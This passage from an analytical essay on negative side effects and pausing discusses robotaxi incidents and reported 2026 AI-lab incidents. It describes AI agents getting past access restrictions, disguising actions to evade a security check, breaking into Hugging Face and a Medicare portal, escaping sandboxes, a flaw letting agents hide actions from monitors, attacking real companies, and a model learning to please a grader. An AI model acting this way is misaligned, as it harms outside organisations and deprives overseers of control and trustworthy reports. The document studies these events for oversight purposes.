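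Before the first stage, the supplier also needs to decide what would make it stop the agent again. It could pause the agent immediately after any wrongful disconnection, and suspend it fully if it tries to bypass the check. At full volume, even an agent that met the target of 1 in 500,000 would cut off a neighbour about once every 50 days, so the rule has to distinguish pausing the agent to investigate from abandoning it.

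A safeguard should also be tested again after it is loosened. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative, then adjusted it to interrupt users less often. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after access returned, but that result is weaker evidence about a later version that interrupts less readily.

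## Robotaxis, from noise complaints to a suspended permit

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, have caused side effects ranging from lost sleep to a pedestrian's severe injuries. Operators and regulators have responded with software updates, recalls, restrictions and, for the company Cruise, a suspended permit.

### Honking and blocked streets

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking idle cars in an open lot beside blocks of flats in San Francisco. The cars honked at one another as they manoeuvred, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had recently added a feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed too close. The company said the feature worked well in the city, but it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks. Waymo updated the software that August without interrupting its service.

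One honk is a mild side effect, but being woken by honking every night is worse, and the neighbours didn't benefit from it. Honking could prevent a collision on a street, but in a car park full of Waymos there was hardly anyone to warn, so the feature mostly produced noise.

The severity of stalled cars is harder to grade. In January 2023, a driverless Cruise car approached the hoses at a fire in San Francisco, and firefighters broke its window to make it stop. By August, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had 55 written reports of robotaxis interfering with her crews that year. The city objected to any expansion, but on 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares throughout the city at all hours.

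The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district. A week after the vote, a Cruise car with a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits for driverless cars, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed to run at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The smaller fleet reduced the public's exposure but did not make an individual stop less dangerous.

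A car that stops for ten minutes on an empty street harms nobody. If an ambulance is behind it, the harm depends on the patient's condition, the length of the delay and whether the ambulance has another way through. These facts can be hard to establish afterwards. That August, Fire Department staff reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who later died. Cruise denied causing a delay and said the ambulance had room to pass.

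A power cut in December 2025 showed that stopping can be much worse when many cars do it at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, describes how a fire at a San Francisco substation knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars should have treated each dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Many instead froze and waited for remote staff to help, as they do when a situation is unclear.

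Waymo had too few staff to handle so many requests. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day. One held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and a crew heading to the substation fire lost several minutes moving another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually demanded that the company stop its service in the city, and it did. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

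Robotaxis in a fleet share software and remote staff, so one fault can stop hundreds of cars at once and leave too few staff to help them. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but rarely all at the same moment for the same reason. An operator who rates the severity of a stalled car by its usual effect on traffic will miss this risk. Halting the service during the blackout was probably right, but it came late and did not clear the cars already stopped in the road.

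### Recalls for gates and school buses

Most of Waymo's recalls have not stopped its service. They are largely legal records of software repairs, and in some cases Waymo had finished the repair before it decided on the recall.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (NHTSA, 2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The agency had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo told it of nine more. None of these collisions injured anyone. An update that reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 made them much less likely, but Waymo's safety board did not decide on a recall until May 2025. *Waymo updates 1,200+ robotaxis in software recall* (Wessling, 2025) reports that the recall did not affect operations. Continuing to operate was a reasonable response to low-speed property damage, although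 hitting a chain could also injure a passenger or someone standing nearby.

The school bus recall is harder to defend. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymos slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the feature could treat a car waiting behind a bus as being in the bus's way and cause it to drive on.

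The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. When it recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In one, a student had just walked in front of the car and had not yet reached the kerb when it drove on past the bus, according to the district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. On 24 November, the NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request, saying that its recent updates were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo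 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

Waymo's software repair may not have fixed the school bus violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query into the repair's effectiveness in November 2026 because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Human error also contributed. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics.

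The district had asked for a restriction, not a suspension. A pause of a few hours on school days would have cost Waymo some fares, while the likely harm from a repeat was a child's death. With so little evidence that the repair worked, Waymo should have accepted the request and resumed driving during those hours after a trial period without violations.

### Floods, construction zones and the freeway ban

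Waymo responded faster to floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down but did not stop, and ended up in a creek. That day the company used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records these limits as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one. The restriction removed much of the danger while letting the cars keep working elsewhere.

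Restrictions worked less well on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymos drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

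The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resuming freeway operations on 25 June, though *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California from 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, while continuing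 tests with trained staff behind the wheel. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the faults.

No one was hurt in the closed lanes, but the DMV acted because a car at freeway speed could kill several construction workers and because the earlier restriction and repair had failed. Waymo's robotaxis continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on city streets, where that danger does not arise.

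On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand and follows a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a Waymo's view of an officer (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo had completed the update for hand-directed traffic on 6 November but was still working on the repair for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

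| Fault | Vehicles | Known harm | Service during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | Continued |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | No collisions, at least one near miss | Continued |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | One empty car swept away | Continued, with limits by weather and place |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | None reported | Freeway driving restricted |
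| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No collisions or injuries | City streets only |
| Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | One collision | Continued on city streets |

The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet at the time.

### The Cruise crash

The most serious case involved Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

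The first impact would have been hard for anyone to avoid, but the car's software caused the dragging. It wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane. Cruise's engineers had chosen this response because pulling over is usually a safe way to stop. The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

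Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that it saw video only up to the first stop, that Cruise did not mention the second movement, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the first meeting.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators. Staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings and relied on it to show what had happened, but poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing the crucial part. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive.

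On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation, that they posed an unreasonable risk in testing, and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The company could still test with a safety driver. Two days later, it halted driverless operations in every other city, saying it needed to rebuild public trust.

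In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its workforce. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the view that a bad internet connection was the main problem.

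Cruise began returning to the road in 2024, first with human drivers in Phoenix, then in tests with safety drivers in several cities, including two near San Francisco. It never regained permission to run cars without drivers in California. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension had set Cruise back badly, but it was not the only cause of GM's decision.

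### Injury and trust as separate grounds

The woman's injury and Cruise's failure to disclose it fully at once supported the suspension for different reasons. The injury showed that a Cruise car could move after a crash without checking whether someone was underneath. That danger would have justified a pause even if Cruise had disclosed everything immediately, at least until it installed and tested the new software.

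An incomplete disclosure prevents a regulator from judging how dangerous a car is. The DMV relied on Cruise for video, crash reports and descriptions of repairs. Once it had reason to doubt these, it could not safely accept the company's word that a software update had solved the problem. It needed evidence about the company as well as the car. The DMV did not say in its order how much weight it gave each ground, so nobody can tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid.

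An earlier death supports looking beyond the software. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point out that the software failed to identify her and that the safety driver was looking at a phone. Managers could review safety drivers' behavior but rarely did. Federal investigators therefore attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture", so better pedestrian detection would have fixed only part of the problem.

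Trust can also be a poor ground for suspension. A company that is polite and files its paperwork promptly may still run dangerous cars, and an official may punish a rude company more harshly than the risk warrants. The DMV's 2026 freeway ban is based on firmer evidence, because anyone can check that the cars entered construction zones again after Waymo installed its fix.

### Whether suspension costs lives

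If robotaxis crash less often than people do, suspending them may cause more injuries than it prevents. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found that Waymo cars without a human driver had 85 percent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. Head Topics reports that Waymo has since claimed a 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes.

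By a rough estimate, suspending Waymo's whole service for a year would add about 22 serious-injury crashes if people drove every mile its cars would have driven. Suppose Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips average five miles, and human drivers have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. People driving those 2.5 million miles would have 0.5 such crashes a week, and Waymo, with 85 percent fewer, would have 0.075. The increase would be smaller if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home.

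The comparison has weaknesses. Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, although outsiders can check much of the crash data. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so the human crash rate includes an estimate of the unreported ones. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, but Waymo has had so few of those that its rate is uncertain. And 56.7 million miles is far too few to compare death rates.

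Averages can also hide conditions in which the cars do badly. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human drivers in most situations, but estimated their odds of crashing as about five times higher at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The data came from several companies' crash reports and lacked a good measure of how often each kind of vehicle drove in these conditions, so the results may not apply to Waymo.

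Crash rates exclude obstruction, so a stationary robotaxi that delays an ambulance does not count towards them, even if the patient dies. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a critic of the industry, estimates that each obstruction takes about 20 minutes to resolve, GSMinfo reports.

Comparing the car with a human driver can also help in judging a single crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the surroundings. Waymo's estimate does not settle this, because a more careful driver might have approached the school more slowly.

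The evidence is a strong reason not to take Waymo off city streets for a fault that occurs only on freeways. It has little bearing on the freeway ban, because Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets. It also doesn't excuse passing school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall, but the district's proposal would have kept the service running for most of the day. A company that can avoid a grave harm with little disruption should do so even if its cars are already safer than human drivers.

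The argument is weakest when the regulator doubts the company's figures. In September 2023, Cruise claimed 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. After the crash, it estimated that, without the repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the rate assumed above, human drivers would have 2 to 20 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so the dragging fault alone would hardly have changed the comparison. But these estimates relied on Cruise's own analysis, and the DMV had just found that Cruise had misrepresented a crash.

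## AI agents and the laboratories' pauses of 2026

Most of the incidents that made AI companies stop work in 2026 happened during training or testing, before the models had customers, but much of the harm still fell on people outside the companies. Companies often switch off a model's usual safeguards during tests to find out how much it can do, so a model may be more dangerous before its release than after.

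### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a long-running internal model. The clearest harm the model caused was a leak. During a test, it found a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked its access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

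OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it. Six later records on the benchmark cite the method, including one set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak could not be undone, but the harm was mild, since OpenAI lost some secrecy and everyone else gained a useful technique. The likely harm was more serious, because a model that gets past restrictions to publish a training method could publish confidential data the same way.

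In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and stated openly that it was avoiding the check. OpenAI stopped all internal use of the model and restored limited access several weeks before the July announcement. OpenAI found that one cause was its models becoming worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them.

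### The Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level control of parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. One agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

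Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its login credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. The agents also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI identified itself as that party five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

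OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed, and the investigation showed that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

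Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Part of the problem was that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

After discovering the link on 20 July, OpenAI stopped the hacking test and cut its research systems' access to the internet. It stopped work with the family of models involved by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says in an update on the incident that it has deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

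### The training pause in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Smaller training runs continued, as did other research and work on customer products. OpenAI's largest planned RL run remained on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

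There was good reason for this pause, even though it mostly affected models that had not attacked Hugging Face. On 19 July, a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access inside OpenAI. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next flagship model. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some internal activities involving the new model.

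A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to better-protected systems, starting with safety research. OpenAI now also monitors more of its training and testing, which takes an estimated
 total of about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found an earlier breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search its records. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain restricted data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on government emails and text messages.

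Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had to investigate the breach and secure the portal. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. The agent accessed three other systems, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting.

The breach went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not raise it. The security team did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that address once a day, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

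Nobody could suspend the agent before they knew it was misbehaving. By August, the most useful thing OpenAI could do was warn the agency about the flaw in its portal. The data was not especially sensitive, but the delay made the side effect worse because a criminal could have found the same flaw during those weeks.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which draws on BBC coverage, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to settle with their technical counterparts. OpenAI now notifies the affected organisation before it fully understands what happened, which Kwon said had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

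In November, the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review prompted by the incident. It plans legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such breaches immediately and would create a regulator that can impose penalties (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting. At present, companies largely decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach.

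### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and no serious harm to outsiders is known. Even so, the company stopped RL training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October.

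During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its research systems. The agents found new flaws and reached the live internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, explained that the company had repaired the flaws and moved training into offline environments. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This is a fairly weak assurance, since it rules out only the easy routes and the agents at Hugging Face had worked hard.

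On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also reported several weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

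### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. One outside company had built all the tests. Claude was told in the tests that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

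The harm varied across the four incidents. In its later assessment, Anthropic says it is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with the same name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months.

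The first search missed the January incident because it left out some of the records. Anthropic then had software scan about 481 million transcripts and Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found nothing else as severe. Other developers had similar problems, and Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company's mistake.

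Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal ones. For several weeks it also paused its riskier RL environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better monitor.

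Outside testers must now check that each test is isolated and solvable, and a monitor must be able to alert a person and end the test. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

Anthropic had acted on some earlier signs. In February, it discarded three days of training for Mythos Preview because the model was learning to please a grader instead of doing its tasks properly. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them for repair. These measures did not prevent the incidents, though Anthropic suspects they prevented worse ones.

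### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the model had harmed anyone. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Withholding the model was an easier decision than stopping a service, because no customers depended on it yet and the company could release it later if the tests turned out to be too pessimistic. The delay meant lost revenue and later benefits to users, but a release could have exposed a very large number of people to a fault the company already knew about.

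Holding back a release does not stop internal use, and the breaches at Hugging Face, Medicare and the organizations affected in Anthropic's case all came from internal use or testing. Deciding whether to release a model therefore does not settle whether the company can safely keep training it or give it tools.

### Whether disobedience counts as a side effect

The breaches fit the definition of a negative side effect because they were undesired and occurred while the agents pursued assigned tasks. OpenAI calls its agents' actions "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned tasks in its four incidents. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude attacks on an AI system from their definition, but that exclusion doesn't apply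 here because the AI systems carried out the attacks.

One argument against this reading is that the break-ins were part of the agents' plans. A robot that knocks over a vase gains nothing from breaking it, but OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face because they expected to find something useful there. Amodei and colleagues treated gaming a score, or reward hacking, as a separate problem from side effects, and OpenAI discusses the breach partly as reward hacking. Cheating also defeats the purpose of a test, so the developer may not get the intended effect at all.

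Saisubramanian and colleagues also attribute side effects to what an agent doesn't know. The car that stopped for gulls needed only better information, but telling the long-horizon model about the security check would not have helped, because it already knew about the check and said it was getting around it. Their seven properties don't include whether an agent has broken an instruction.

The incidents involved different degrees of disobedience. The long-horizon model had an explicit instruction to post only to Slack, although the benchmark's instructions contradicted it. At Hugging Face, the agents got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet. Anthropic's models less clearly disobeyed, because their instructions did not limit where they could search and they were falsely told that they had no internet access. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet"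 instead.

Ignorance does not fully excuse the behaviour of Anthropic's models either. The company first said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added signs that it did not, it attacked much less often.

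The most useful approach is to grade the harm as a side effect and record the disobedience separately. Hugging Face's losses would have been just as severe if the agents had got in by accident. The disobedience does affect which remedy will work, because better information can correct an agent that makes an honest mistake, but an agent that knowingly gets around one restriction may get around the next. Between 5 and 7 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and let the tests resume, but the agents found another way out within a day.

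### Partial and complete stops

No company stopped everything. The table shows how much of the work each decision affected.

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | All internal use of the model | Until new safeguards were ready | Work with other models |
| Hugging Face, July | The hacking test, the main model involved and its derivatives | Main model locked away | Other training, under new limits |
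| OpenAI, August | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs, other research and products |
| OpenAI, September | RL training and internal use of the most advanced models | 11 days | Released products |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August | Released products |
| Anthropic's RL training | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Other RL environments |
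| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned release | October date dropped | Existing products |

OpenAI's worst decision was probably to let the hacking test continue on 27 June. Agents were already acting outside the test's limits, and pausing one evaluation for a day would not have affected customers. The staff on call may not have known that another team had seen unauthorised internet use a month earlier, but not knowing was a reason to pause and ask. OpenAI also resumed too soon on 7 July, since two days of repairs could hardly show that no other route existed.

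The partial stop in August is easier to defend. OpenAI shut down the model that had done most of the damage and slowed training of its most capable models, while smaller runs let it test the new safeguards. But the September incident showed that its research systems still had gaps. Stopping all the most advanced models was sensible because a fault in shared systems could affect any of them. OpenAI also acted much sooner in September. It began the pause on the day of the incident, whereas in the summer 55 days passed between the first observed internet use and the discovery of the Hugging Face breach.

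Anthropic's partial stop was reasonable for the tests, where the immediate fault was an open internet connection. It is harder to tell whether the company should have paused more of its training. In simulations of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real systems, and it expects the safeguards on its released models to prevent most such actions. The newer models still need strong isolation during tests that switch those safeguards off.

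The laboratories made most of these decisions by judgement after an event. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach beyond its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the document. Astra was a partial exception. After OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level, it required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security to all Astra work.

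OpenAI has since added a more specific rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. When a monitor detects one, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who needed a reason to stop the test on 27 June would instead have needed proof that it was safe to continue. The rule covers only the activity that raised the alarm, so the much wider pause in September still depended on judgement.

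### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic made a serious argument that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that falls behind also has less opportunity to study the most capable models and less influence on industry standards.

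Critics replied that a pledge is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. A company can also nearly always find a competitor close enough to justify continuing. If every developer reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause.

The events of the summer give each side some support. Anthropic paused tests and training although no pledge required it to, and it did not wait for its competitors. But the pauses were short and most of its work continued, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop for a year. The old pledge might not have helped with a misconfigured test, since it depended on a model's capabilities and the safeguards for them.

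Anthropic now wants the whole industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of slowing down together. Such an agreement would resolve the company's objection to pausing alone. Until one exists, each company still decides when its own systems are too dangerous to run.
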